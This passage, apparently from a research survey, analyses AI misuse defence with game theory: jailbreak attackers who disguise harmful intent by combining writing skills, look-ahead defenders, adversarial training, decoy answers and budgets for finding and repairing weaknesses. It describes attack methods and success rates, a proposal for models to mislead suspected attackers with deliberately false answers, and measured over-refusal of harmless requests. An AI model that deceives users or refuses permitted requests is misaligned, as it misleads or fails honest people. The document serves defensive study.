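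*v*<sub>*t*−1</sub>(*h*) = max over *a* of *v*<sub>*t*</sub>(*h*, *a*, BR(*a*)).

Solving this game by backward induction gives a subgame-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the defender's reply and the attacker's follow-up are the best available after every possible conversation, including those that would never occur if both sides played well. This rules out threats that are not credible.

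In the model, both players see everything that has happened, but in practice the defender doesn't know whether it is talking to a misuser.

The payoffs are a bigger problem, because the defender gets more from a block than from a safe interaction and the game contains no legitimate users. If every refusal counts as a block, a defender that refused every prompt would always get 1, the highest possible payoff. The game must therefore include legitimate users before it can help a developer choose between refusing and redirecting.

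### When a harmless reply helps a misuser

Suppose 90% of the people who send an ambiguous prompt are legitimate users (the numbers here are illustrative). A refusal does 1 unit of harm to each of them and makes a misuser give up. A redirection satisfies the legitimate users and contains nothing harmful, but it shows a misuser what the model will discuss. The misuser then sends follow-ups, each with a 10% chance of succeeding and doing 30 units of harm.

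Refusing the first prompt loses 0.9 units on average. Redirecting loses an average of 3 units (0.1 × 30) times the misuser's chance of eventual success. If the misuser can make three follow-ups, that chance is 27% and the expected loss is 0.81, so the defender should redirect. With four follow-ups, the chance is 34% and the expected loss is 1.03, so the defender should refuse. A defender that judged only the current reply would redirect in both cases, because the reply itself does no harm.

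The developer could also keep the redirection and end the conversation after three follow-ups. That works only if the misuser can't continue in a new conversation, so the developer needs to detect misuse across conversations and accounts.

### A defender that looks ahead

Backward induction is impractical for real conversations because there are too many possible prompts. Han and Zhu's defender explores a sample of them instead. After each prompt that gets a safe reply, it generates prompts that an attacker might send next and tries them on the model. If one produces a harmful answer, the defender can act before anyone sends that prompt.

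In the 2025 version, the defender blocks, redirects or filters the current prompt. In a 2026 revision, it stores the dangerous prompts it has simulated and any that have actually succeeded, then blocks new prompts that are close to them in meaning. To measure closeness, it converts each prompt to a list of numbers and compares the lists. The threshold for blocking is a similarity of about 0.94 or higher, where 1 is the maximum.

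Han and Zhu tested the revised defender on DeepSeek-V3 against automated attackers that explored possible prompts for 50, 100 or 200 rounds. The table shows how many successful jailbreaks the stronger of two attackers achieved, averaged over five runs.

| Rounds | Without the defender | With the defender | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 71% |
| 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 | 62% |
| 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 | 50% |

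The defender prevented many jailbreaks, but a smaller share of them as the attacker got more rounds. A misuser who needs only one harmful answer would probably get it at any of these budgets. The defence helps by raising the number of rounds the attacker needs per success, from three to about ten with a budget of 50 rounds, and from two and a half to five with a budget of 200.

The defender was less effective on other models. Over 100 rounds, it cut the stronger attacker's successes by 42% on Qwen-Plus, 35% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% on Llama 3.1 70B. The drop on Llama, from 33.8 successes to 27.2, was about as large as the typical variation between runs, so it could be due to chance.

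Han and Zhu claim that their defender brings the game to a local equilibrium, in which an attacker who tries prompts close to a safe one will gain at most a small amount, *ε*, on average. Their evidence is a pair of two-dimensional maps of the successful prompts, which form dense clusters without the defender and scattered points with it.

The maps only weakly support the claim, because fewer successes will look sparser on any map and the mapping method can distort the distances between points. Han and Zhu give no value for *ε*, though they could estimate it by sampling many prompts near each safe one and counting how many succeed. Even a very small *ε* would not rule out successful prompts further away, and the attacker still found 39 successful prompts in 200 rounds.

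The experiment also included no legitimate users. All the blocked prompts came from an attacker, so the small number of blocks does not show that the defender is well targeted, although Han and Zhu infer that it is. Each prompt the defender remembers adds a region in which it refuses everyone, so false refusals could increase the longer it runs.

### More disguises than a filter can learn

A misuser can ask for the same thing in many ways. *Concealment of Intent* (Wu, Umrawal and Varshney, 2025) models an attacker who hides a harmful aim by using one of several writing "skills", and a defender whose filter reads both the prompt and the answer. The attacker's aim is *i* with probability *p*(*i*). The defender has a total capacity *c* to spread over pairs of aims and skills, and one unit assigned to a pair catches every attack that uses that pair. The attacker gets 1 if the filter misses the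 attack and 0 if it doesn't.

An attacker who knows which disguise the filter handles worst will use only that one. For any given aim, the defender should therefore spread its capacity evenly, since extra accuracy against the other disguises achieves nothing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, let the attacker combine skills. If there are *N* possible combinations, they find that the attacker's success rate at equilibrium is

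1 − (*c*/*N*) × max *p*(*i*).

The defender reaches this value by devoting all its capacity to the most common aim. The 2025 paper had Σ *p*(*i*)<sup>2</sup> in place of max *p*(*i*) because its defender divided capacity among aims in proportion to how common they were, which is a slightly worse strategy. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three aims with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, ten skills and a capacity of 2. If the attacker uses one skill at a time, the attacker succeeds 92.4% of the time when the defender divides its capacity proportionally and 90% of the time when it defends only against the most common aim. In practice, a developer should weight each aim by its harm as well as its frequency.

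Combining skills helps the attacker because the number of combinations grows much faster than the defender's capacity. In the last column of the table, each added skill makes the answer 5 percentage points less useful, which is again an illustrative assumption.

| Skills per prompt | Combinations | Attacker's success rate | Success rate × usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90.0% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 45 | 97.8% | 0.93 |
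| 3 | 120 | 99.2% | 0.89 |

Wu and colleagues add this loss of usefulness in an appendix to the 2026 paper. A heavily disguised request tends to produce a heavily disguised answer, which the misuser must decipher. The misuser therefore has a best number of skills to combine, two in this example, so a developer can concentrate its testing on moderately complex disguises.

They also tested the effect of variety on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, protected by a filter. With two skills to choose from, 20% of attempts got past the filter and gave at least slight help with the harmful aim. That share rose to 45% with ten skills and 50% with pairs of skills. The increase fits the theory, although moving from single skills to pairs made only a small difference.

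The equilibrium formula assumes that training a filter on one combination gives no protection against any other, but real filters generalise to some extent. If what a filter learned about one disguise carried over fully to all the others, a filter with a capacity of 2 would catch every attack with either of the two most common aims, and the attacker's success rate would fall from 90% to 20%. A developer may therefore gain more from a filter that generalises well than from one with greater capacity.

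### Misleading the attacker

Wu and colleagues propose another way to reach an attacker success rate of 20%. The defender creates a false weak point by accepting some disguised requests and returning harmless, uninformative answers. The attacker mistakes these for successes and keeps using the same disguise. The defender then needs to guard only that disguise for each aim, and with a capacity of 2 it can do so perfectly for the two most common aims. In general, for a whole-number capacity *c*, the attacker's success rate is one minus the combined probability of the *c* most common aims, so it no longer depends on the number of combinations.

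In experiments on six models, this defence reduced the share of helpful answers by between 40% and 71%. The researchers forced the attacker to use the disguises that each system already handled best, instead of tricking the attacker into choosing them. Wu and colleagues rightly say in the 2025 paper that a developer could do better by strengthening the filter at the false weak points. But the test also assumed that the deception always works, and even then the attacker got some help from GPT-4 in about 31% of attempts, down from 52%.

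An attacker who sees through the deception succeeds more often than under the honest defence, because the defender has left every other disguise unguarded. If a share *d* of attackers see through it, the average success rate across all attackers in the example is 0.2(1 − *d*) + *d* = 0.2 + 0.8*d*. If *d* is below 87.5%, this is lower than the 90% that the honest defence allows. If a better filter cut the success rate under the honest defence to 50%, misleading attackers would be worthwhile only if *d* were below 37.5%.

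Some evidence about *d* comes from computer networks, where defenders set up decoy machines called honeypots. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI agent correctly identified 19% of honeypots without help and 97% when its instructions included clues to look for. In the example, those rates would give average success rates of 35% and 98%. Decoy machines differ from decoy answers, so the figures are mainly a warning that misleading feedback can stop working once people share advice on recognising it.

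Some misusers can check answers more easily than others. Someone who asks for code can run it and find out within minutes whether it works. A novice following a long scientific procedure may not discover a false step for weeks, if ever. Misleading answers are therefore likely to work better against the novice, who loses more time to each one.

Deception has produced better results in protecting web applications. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used decoys to identify AI agents attacking an application, then sent their later requests to an isolated copy. This reduced one agent's real break-ins from 26 of 40 tasks to 5. In about half of the runs with decoys, another attacker succeeded against the copy while the real application was unharmed. A chatbot developer has no equivalent of the copy, because a correct answer to a harmful request is harmful wherever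 it comes from. A decoy answer therefore has to be vague or wrong, and a capable misuser can notice that.

### The cost to honest users

A legitimate user who is refused knows to look for help elsewhere, while one who gets a false answer may act on it. Suppose a parent asks whether the fumes from two cleaning products are dangerous, and the defender mistakes this for an attempt to make a poison. If the defender falsely replies that the fumes are safe, someone could be injured. If people learn that a model sometimes gives false answers on purpose, they also have reason to distrust its correct ones.

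In the earlier example, 90% of the people who sent an ambiguous prompt were legitimate. Suppose, for illustration, that believing a false answer does a legitimate user 5 units of harm and being refused does 1. Misleading everyone who sends the prompt would then do legitimate users an average of 4.5 units of harm per request, compared with 0.9 for refusing everyone. The developer would have to be far surer of a user's intentions before misleading them than before refusing.

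A vague but true answer is safer, although it still wastes the time of a legitimate user who doesn't realise that the model is withholding detail. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) proposes testing users with decoy replies, which offer options that look dangerous but contain no usable instructions. The system then judges the user's intent from their response. This could reduce false refusals, provided that curious people choose the decoy options less often than misusers do.

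*HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a defence that misleads attackers over several turns. It reports a 149% improvement in its measure of how much of an attacker's resources the defence consumes. The paper also says the defence does not affect benign queries, which a developer should check on its own traffic, especially on legitimate questions about dangerous subjects.

### Training against a learned attacker

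A developer can also improve the model itself by training it against another model that plays the attacker. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) trains the two together. The attacker starts from a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its meaning. The defender replies, and a third model acts as judge.

| Original request | The defender's reward is for | The attacker's reward is for |
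|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Offering safe, related information | Making the defender comply |
| Harmless | Answering helpfully | Making the defender avoid the question |

Unlike Han and Zhu's payoffs, the second row gives the defender a reason not to refuse everything. The game is also not zero-sum, because in a zero-sum version the attacker would win whenever the defender gave any bad reply, including gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a safe alternative. The attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, and the defender would learn little about harmful requests. With the separate rewards in the table, the attacker gains nothing from gibberish and has to make a harmful request seem harmless or a harmless one seem harmful.

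Both models also pay a penalty for moving too far from how they wrote before training. The defender maximises the average of

*R* − *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*)/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)),

where *R* is its reward, *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that it gives the reply *y* to the prompt *x*, and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the same probability for the original model. The attacker's objective has the same form. A larger *β* keeps the models closer to their original behaviour. In practice, the judge picks the better of two replies instead of giving each a score, because language models make such comparisons more reliably.

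Paulus and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN in the table are fixed sets of test prompts, MMLU tests general knowledge, and Arena-Hard compares the quality of answers.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 6.4% |
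| Attack success, DAN | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| MMLU score | 71.8 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Arena-Hard score | 55.5 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 41.0 |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 100% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 69.9% |

Both models became much safer on most tests without losing general ability. Paulus and colleagues say the models became only slightly less willing to answer harmless requests. That description is reasonable for Qwen, but Llama went from refusing about 1% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests to refusing 30%. These requests resemble harmful ones, so Llama would refuse a smaller share of ordinary requests. On another set of harmless requests, Llama answered slightly more than before.

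The learning attacker accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers stopped the attacker from getting better at jailbreaking, Qwen's WildJailbreak failure rate still fell to 16.6%, compared with 8.5% when the attacker kept learning. On HarmBench, the two rates were almost the same, at 5.1% and 4.7%.

The evidence for separate rewards is also mixed. In an earlier method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both sides of a zero-sum game. Qwen trained this way had failure rates of 16.8% on HarmBench and 41.1% on WildJailbreak. With the most similar version of the new method, in which the judge scores each reply, the rates were 14.9% and 22.3%. That version changed the rewards and used two separate models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rewards from that of using two models.

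### Opponents outside the training

In the idealised game, the best defender gives the best possible reply to every prompt, so it doesn't matter which attacker it trained against. A real model learns mainly from its training prompts. These came from an attacker that had to stay close to ordinary language and could send only one message per attempt, so the defender got little practice with unusual text or long conversations.

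Paulus and colleagues tested the trained defenders against three other automated attacks that adapt to their target. Two write readable prompts, and their success rates against Qwen fell from 45% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10%. The third produces unreadable text, which the training was not designed to cover, and its success rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%, slightly worse than the 23.4% that Self-RedTeam achieved. Llama also remained vulnerable to some readable prompts, failing on 42% of the DAN prompts after training, compared with 32.3% for the version trained with Self-RedTeam.

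The attacker used in training succeeded on only 11.3% of requests against the finished Qwen defender, even with ten tries at each. But it stopped learning when the defender did, so it was never trained against the finished defence. A developer that used this figure to estimate how hard the defender is to evade would badly underestimate a misuser who had the third attack. The developer should instead freeze the finished defender, train a new attacker against it from scratch, add attacks that played no part in the training, and plan for the highest success rate among them all.

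## Dividing a budget between finding weaknesses and repairing them

However well a developer trains its model, somebody will probably find another weakness in it. The developer can pay testers to find the weakness first, or pay for a quicker repair after a misuser has found it. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) work out how to divide a budget between the two and examine when repeated patching can close every weakness.

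### A race to find the weakness

The game concerns a single weakness, such as a universal jailbreak that nobody has discovered yet. The defender moves first and commits to a discovery rate *m* and a repair rate *μ*. Its testers take 1/*m* units of time on average to find the weakness. If an attacker finds it first, the defender takes 1/*μ* units on average to stop the attacker.

The attacker sees both rates and chooses how much effort, *a*, to put into searching. Each unit of effort adds *r* to the attacker's own discovery rate, which is therefore *ra*. Each side's chance of finding the weakness in the next hour stays the same however long it has been looking. The attacker's chance of winning the race is then its share of the combined rate:

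*p* = *ra*/(*ra* + *m*).

If the defender wins the race, it closes the weakness and nobody is harmed. If the attacker wins, a compromise begins and lasts until the defender repairs the weakness. The expected compromise time is *p*/*μ*, counting races the defender wins as zero.

The attacker gains *v* for each unit of time that the weakness stays usable and pays *c* for each unit of effort, so its payoff is

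*vp*/*μ* − *ca*.

The defender loses *L* per unit of compromise time. It already has some capacity, represented by the baseline rates *m*<sub>0</sub> and *μ*<sub>0</sub>, and can raise discovery at a price of *κ* per unit and repair at a price of *η* per unit. Its total loss is

*κ*(*m* − *m*<sub>0</sub>) + *η*(*μ* − *μ*<sub>0</sub>) + *Lp*/*μ*.

### When the attacker stops searching

One more unit of effort changes the attacker's payoff by *vrm*/(*μ*(*ra* + *m*)<sup>2</sup>) − *c*. This amount shrinks as effort grows, so the attacker should keep adding effort until it reaches zero. Writing *θ* for *vr*/*c*, that happens when (*ra* + *m*)<sup>2</sup> = *θm*/*μ*, which gives

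*ra* = √(*θm*/*μ*) − *m*.

If the right side is zero or negative, the attacker does best by not searching at all. The condition for deterrence is therefore

*mμ* ≥ *θ* = *vr*/*c*.

If the condition fails, substituting the attacker's effort into the formula for *p* gives a compromise probability of

*p* = 1 − √(*mμ*/*θ*).

The number *θ* measures how attractive searching is to an attacker. It rises with the value of access and the attacker's skill, and falls as searching becomes more expensive. The defender's discovery and repair rates affect deterrence only through their product, so doubling either one discourages an attacker by the same amount.

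An attacker may respond to better testing by working harder. The attacker's effort rises with *m* until *mμ* reaches a quarter of *θ*, then falls. A developer that improves weak testing could therefore see more attempts in its logs, even though fewer of them lead to a compromise. Faster repair always reduces the attacker's effort, because winning the race is worth less.

### A worked case

In the paper's main example, *v* is 4 and *r* and *c* are both 1, so *θ* is 4. The defender loses 8 per unit of compromise time, and both baseline rates are 1. Majumdar and Chavan describe these numbers as illustrative, and the variations below are also illustrative.

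If the defender buys nothing, the attacker's best effort is √4 − 1 = 1. The two sides then search at the same rate, so the compromise probability is 0.5. A compromise lasts one unit of time on average, so the expected compromise time is 0.5 and the defender's loss is 4.

Now suppose discovery costs 1.5 per unit and repair costs 2. The defender should keep buying each until another unit would prevent no more harm than it costs. Let *s* = √(*mμ*/*θ*), so that *p* = 1 − *s*. An extra unit of discovery prevents *L*/(2*θs*) of harm, and an extra unit of repair prevents *L*(1 − *s*/2)/*μ*<sup>2</sup>. Both figures account for the attacker's change of effort.

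Setting the first equal to 1.5 gives *s* = 8/12 = 2/3, so the compromise probability is 1/3. Setting the second equal to 2 gives *μ*<sup>2</sup> = 8/3, so *μ* is 1.633. Since *mμ* must equal *θs*<sup>2</sup>, or 1.778, *m* is 1.089. The table compares this solution with the alternatives.

| Defender buys | *m* | *μ* | Compromise probability | Expected compromise time | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
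| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 4.000 |
| Discovery only | 1.778 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3.833 |
| Repair only | 1 | 1.648 | 0.358 | 0.217 | 3.034 |
| Both | 1.089 | 1.633 | 0.333 | 0.204 | 3.032 |
| Full deterrence | 2.309 | 1.732 | 0 | 0 | 3.428 |

The last row shows the cheapest way to make *mμ* equal 4. This eliminates the harm but costs 3.43, so the defender does better by spending 1.40 and accepting 1.63 of expected harm.

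Almost all the improvement comes from repair. Spending some of the budget on discovery as well reduces the total loss by less than 0.003, a gain that a developer could reasonably ignore. The choice between repair alone and discovery alone matters far more, because their losses differ by 0.8.

### How prices change the plan

With other prices, the best plan can be to buy neither, one or both, and to deter the attacker completely or only partly. In this example, the defender should buy nothing if discovery costs at least 2 per unit and repair at least 6. Full deterrence is best if discovery costs no more than 1 or repair no more than 0.25. In general, the thresholds for deterrence are

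*κ* ≤ *L*/(2*θ*) or *η* ≤ *Lm*<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup>/(2*θ*<sup>2</sup>),

and meeting either one is enough, provided that the baseline rates don't already deter the attacker.

When repair costs 2 per unit, the defender should deter completely if discovery costs up to 1, buy both discovery and repair without deterring if discovery costs between 1 and 1.56 (though at 1.5 it is barely worth buying), and buy only repair if discovery costs more than that.

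The best plan depends on the harm as much as on the prices. If the defender lost 12 per unit of compromise time instead of 8, full deterrence would become the best plan. A developer that wrongly believed the figure was 8 would then lose 3.85 instead of 3.43. One that believed it was 12 when it was 8 would lose 3.43 instead of 3.03. Either error adds about 0.4 to the loss, so it is not obvious that a developer should lean towards spending more.

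Other safeguards affect the game mainly through *c*, the cost of searching. If a new classifier doubled *c*, *θ* would fall from 4 to 2, and full deterrence would become the best plan, at a cost of 1.40. The earlier optimum was 3.03, so the defender should accept a loss of at most 1.63 from the classifier's computing costs and false refusals. A developer that set the two budgets separately would probably miss this.

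### Shorter compromises that are no rarer

Suppose the price of repair falls from 4 to 2 per unit while the price of discovery stays at 1.5. The defender's best repair rate then rises from 1.155 to 1.633, and its best discovery rate falls from 1.540 to 1.089. The product of the two rates stays at 1.778 and the compromise probability stays at 1/3, but expected compromise time falls from 0.289 to 0.204.

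This happens because the probability depends on the product of the rates, and the best value of that product depends only on the price of discovery, as long as the defender buys some of each. When repair gets cheaper, the defender buys more of it and less discovery. A manager who counted only incidents would see no benefit from the faster repairs, although each incident does less damage.

The result applies only if the defender adjusts its discovery budget. If the defender doubles the repair rate from the baseline and keeps its discovery budget unchanged, the attacker cuts its effort from 1 to 0.41, the compromise probability falls from 0.5 to 0.29, and expected compromise time falls from 0.5 to 0.15. If the attacker had not reduced its effort, expected compromise time would have fallen only to 0.25.

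Repair is especially good at preventing long compromises. The chance that a compromise begins and lasts more than *t* units is *pe*<sup>−*μt*</sup>. For three units, this is 2.5% at the baseline, 1.7% with the best discovery-only plan and 0.25% with the best plan that combines discovery and repair. This reduction matters for misuse that needs weeks of steady help, as in the uplift model described earlier.

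The case for spending on repair is stronger when the attacker's effort costs little. In another of the paper's experiments, discovery costs 0.6, repair costs 1.2 and a unit of the attacker's effort costs only 0.125. A defender that cannot improve its repair rate loses at least 6.57. One that can improve both its discovery and repair rates spends its whole budget on repair and loses 4.10. It is difficult to find weaknesses before an attacker that can search hard, but repair can still reduce what the attacker gains by finding them first.

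### Economics with and without a responsive attacker

Economists had been studying how much to spend on computer security for two decades before this game. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a firm that makes one decision about protecting one set of information. If it spends *z*, an attack succeeds with probability *S*(*z*), and a success loses the firm *L*. The firm chooses *z* to maximise

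(*S*(0) − *S*(*z*))*L* − *z*,

the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends.

For two broad families of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb found that the firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without protection. They also found that the most vulnerable information may not deserve the most money, because it can be too expensive to protect. The 37% limit is a popular rule of thumb, but it depends on the shape of *S*. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) reports that later work proved the limit for any function in which each extra dollar cuts the chance of a breach by no more, in percentage terms, than the dollar before it. *SECAdvisor* (2023), which describes a tool for planning security budgets, mentions a counterexample. The limit can fail if early spending achieves little,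 as it might with a classifier that is useless until the developer has collected enough training data.

Gordon and Loeb's attacker also never reacts, because they fix the probability of an attack and let the firm reduce only the chance that an attack succeeds. Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who sees the defence and decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*, so the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the overall chance of a breach. If an attempt costs *c* and success is worth *G*, the attacker gives up when *s* falls to 1 − *e*<sup>−*c*/*G*</sup>. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach that point the "Price of Deterrence".

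In one of their examples, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and gains the attacker the same amount, and each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. Every $10,000 spent on protection multiplies the attacker's chance of success by its starting value. If that value is 70%, their formulas give the results below.

| Defender spends | Success per attempt | Attempts | Overall chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
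|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 2.1 | 92% | $91,700 |
| $25,700 | 28% | 3.6 | 70% | $95,300 |
| $55,900 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | $55,900 |

The middle row shows the amount that Gordon and Loeb's model would recommend if one attack were certain. A defender who spent that amount would be worse off than one who spent nothing, because the attacker offsets most of the improvement by attacking more often. The best choice is to spend more than twice as much and deter the attacker completely.

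Ebel and Mitra show that the defender's best policy is always to pay for deterrence, pay for partial protection, or pay nothing. A small change in the starting vulnerability can change which of these is best. In this example, deterrence is best until the attack's initial chance of success reaches about 80%, at which point deterrence costs roughly $95,000. Above that level, the defender should spend nothing.

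Majumdar and Chavan's game has no such jumps. Each extra unit of discovery or repair prevents less harm than the one before, so stopping partway can make sense. In Ebel and Mitra's example, the last dollars spent before the misuser is deterred prevent the most harm. Ebel and Mitra's model seems the better fit for a misuser who can keep retrying against the same safeguard at little expense, while Majumdar and Chavan's race is a better fit for one who must find a new weakness before the developer does.

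### Waiting to see what gets attacked

A developer may also be unsure which weakness misusers will exploit. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender who faces many possible threats and can buy a separate defence against each. In every round, the attacker uses the cheapest route still open, if it is profitable. The defender knows roughly what each route costs the attacker but may rank those costs in the wrong order.

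Their example has 25 threats, an asset worth $1 million and a loss of $25,000 from each successful attack. The table compares a defender who can invest only once with one who can add defences after seeing attacks.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences bought, one chance | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at first, more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
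| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At an uncertainty of 1, the defender who can wait buys fewer defences at first and suffers more attacks, but spends the money where it is needed, and the return on security spending rises from 31.2% to 52.8%. At an uncertainty of 4 or more, a defender with only one chance doesn't know what to protect and buys nothing. A defender who can respond later still finds it worthwhile to buy some protection at the start.

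Böhme and Moore compare this with payment cards in Britain. Banks introduced chips and PINs, and fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. Fraudsters then moved to foreign cash machines and purchases that don't require the physical card, faster than the banks had foreseen. An AI developer is in a similar position if it cannot predict which safeguard misusers will try to get around next.

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) support part of the argument without assuming a rational attacker. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, they proved a limit on how much worse a reactive defender can do than one with the best fixed defence, provided the reactive defender learns from all past attacks and does not overreact to the latest one. The reactive defender must also be able to survive several attacks and move its budget freely.

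Those conditions are reasonable for spam and much ordinary fraud, but they fail for a misuser seeking a weapon, because the developer cannot wait for the first successful attack to learn where it should have invested. Böhme and Moore also warn that their model counts only the defender's own losses. Most of the harm from AI misuse falls on other people, so a developer that ignored that harm would wait too long.

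Testing before release can reduce the need to wait. *The Iterated Weakest Link* takes the defender's uncertainty as given, but *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model so that security work during development reduces that uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. Some evidence from healthcare also favours early spending. Bitsight's *Security Risk Management* describes a study of 2,386 healthcare organisations over five years, in which investments made before a breach were associated with fewer security failures than investments made in reaction to one. The study was observational, and organisations that plan ahead may have had fewer failures because they are better run in other ways.

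### Can the developer know the rates?

Majumdar and Chavan's solutions matched the results of their numerical optimisation and simulated races. This supports the algebra, but the model uses no data on real attacks. A developer could estimate *μ* from its records of how long past jailbreaks stayed usable, and *r* from red-team hours. Estimating *m* would be harder, because the developer would need to know how often it finds a weakness before any misuser does, and its records leave out jailbreaks that nobody noticed.

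All the prices in the game are per weakness, so a yearly budget has to be divided by the number of weaknesses it covers. As an illustration, a team that costs $1 million a year and deals with 20 weaknesses costs $50,000 per weakness. If the number of weaknesses doubles and the team can handle them all equally well, that cost halves, and deterrence may become worth buying.

In this game, modest errors about the attacker do limited damage. If the attacker in the worked case values access at 5 instead of 4, the plan meant to deter it leaves a compromise probability of 11% and a total loss of 3.92. In the earlier friction example, by contrast, an hour too little friction let in every fraudster. But the game has only one attacker, and if a developer faces several types, each has its own *θ*.

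A more serious danger, as in the earlier three-move game, is that the attacker doesn't know about the investment. Suppose the defender pays for full deterrence, but the attacker believes both rates are still 1 and searches with an effort of 1. The compromise probability is then 30%, and the total loss is 4.82, which is worse than buying nothing. The loss would be 3.74 under the cheaper plan, with some of each. A developer should therefore pay for full deterrence only if it can credibly show how fast it is, for example by publishing its repair times.

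In the model, automated testing and human red-teaming are perfect substitutes, so the defender should buy only whichever gives more discovery per dollar. That conclusion is hard to accept when the two find different things. Expert red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's bounty missed, which is a reason to pay for more than one kind of testing, even if one looks cheaper.

Legitimate users do not appear in the game either, and Majumdar and Chavan leave limits on harm to ordinary use for future work. Adding a fixed loss from false refusals to every repair would not change the best budget, because in this model the defender eventually closes the weakness whoever finds it first. The best budget would change if faster repairs were cruder. For example, a team that must respond within an hour may block a whole subject, while one with a week could block only the jailbreak. The developer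 should then count the extra false refusals as a drawback of faster repair, which would favour spending on discovery.

### When a single answer does the damage

The model also assumes that harm grows steadily for as long as the weakness stays open. This fits a spammer who sends messages all day, but not a misuser who needs only one dangerous answer, because the misuser still has that answer if the weakness is repaired an hour later.

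Suppose instead that a compromise does 8 units of harm and gives the attacker 4 units of value, both immediately. With the other numbers unchanged, repair no longer affects the attacker's decision or the defender's harm. The compromise probability becomes 1 − √(*m*/4), and the best plan is to raise *m* to 1.778 and spend nothing on repair, for a total loss of 3.83. A defender that kept the earlier plan, which relied mostly on repair, would lose 5.23, more than the 4 it would lose by buying nothing.

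Many kinds of misuse combine the two. If the first answer is worth *V* to the attacker and continued access is worth *v* per unit of time, the condition for deterrence becomes

*m* ≥ (*r*/*c*)(*V* + *v*/*μ*).

With *V* and *v* both equal to 2 and *r* and *c* equal to 1, the attacker gives up only if the defender's discovery rate is at least 2 + 2/*μ*. Faster repair can reduce the second term almost to zero, but the defender must still find weaknesses at a rate of at least 2, which is twice the baseline.

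## Responding in rounds to a misuse campaign

The budget games covered one weakness at a time. In a misuse campaign, a group that loses one account or jailbreak can usually try another, so the developer has to keep responding. Each response uses some of the developer's resources and may also show the group what the developer knows.

### One round of the cycle

A round of the contest has six moves, although some of them overlap in practice.

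| Move | What the developer can learn | What the misuser can learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | That one account looks suspicious | Usually nothing | False alarms, investigators' time |
| Link accounts | The group's size and aims | Usually nothing | Innocent users wrongly linked |
| Watch or block | Methods and targets (watching), or whether the group returns (blocking) | From a ban, that the developer has noticed | Harm while watching, or losing sight of the group |
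| Patch | Whether the repair stops the attack | Which requests no longer work | Engineering time, false refusals |
| Check old repairs | Whether the patch undid earlier ones | Nothing | Computing power, delay |
| Share warnings | What other companies and victims have seen | How much the developer knows, if the warning is public | Legal review, loss of secrecy |

Detection can start from a single refusal or an outside tip. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. In another case, a tip from outside researchers led Anthropic to a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic.

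Many requests fall into what OpenAI describes as a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating a text or building a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on context. Linking accounts supplies some of that context. The French advertising agency described earlier ran about 70 news sites that looked independent, but their shared hosting allowed Anthropic to trace them all to one account.

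Linking accounts on weak evidence can implicate innocent people. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, 50 of which belong to a campaign, and a linking rule catches 40 of the 50 but also one in 10,000 of the others (illustrative rates). The rule flags about 140 accounts, of which about 100 are innocent. Now suppose the developer also requires a second, unrelated sign that 80% of the campaign's accounts show and 1% of the others do. That leaves 32 campaign accounts and about one innocent account.

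### Watching or blocking

A developer that bans the accounts it has found stops their activity but alerts the rest of the group. If it quietly watches them instead, it may find more accounts, but the misuse continues.

In this illustrative example, a group has ten accounts, each doing one unit of harm a day, and the developer has found four. While the developer watches in secret, it finds half of the remaining accounts each day. Once it bans anyone, the others become careful and it finds only 5% of them a day, so each lasts 20 days on average.

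| Days of watching before the ban | Harm while watching | Accounts missed | Harm from missed accounts | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.5 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.75 | 15 | 45 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.38 | 7.5 | 47.5 |

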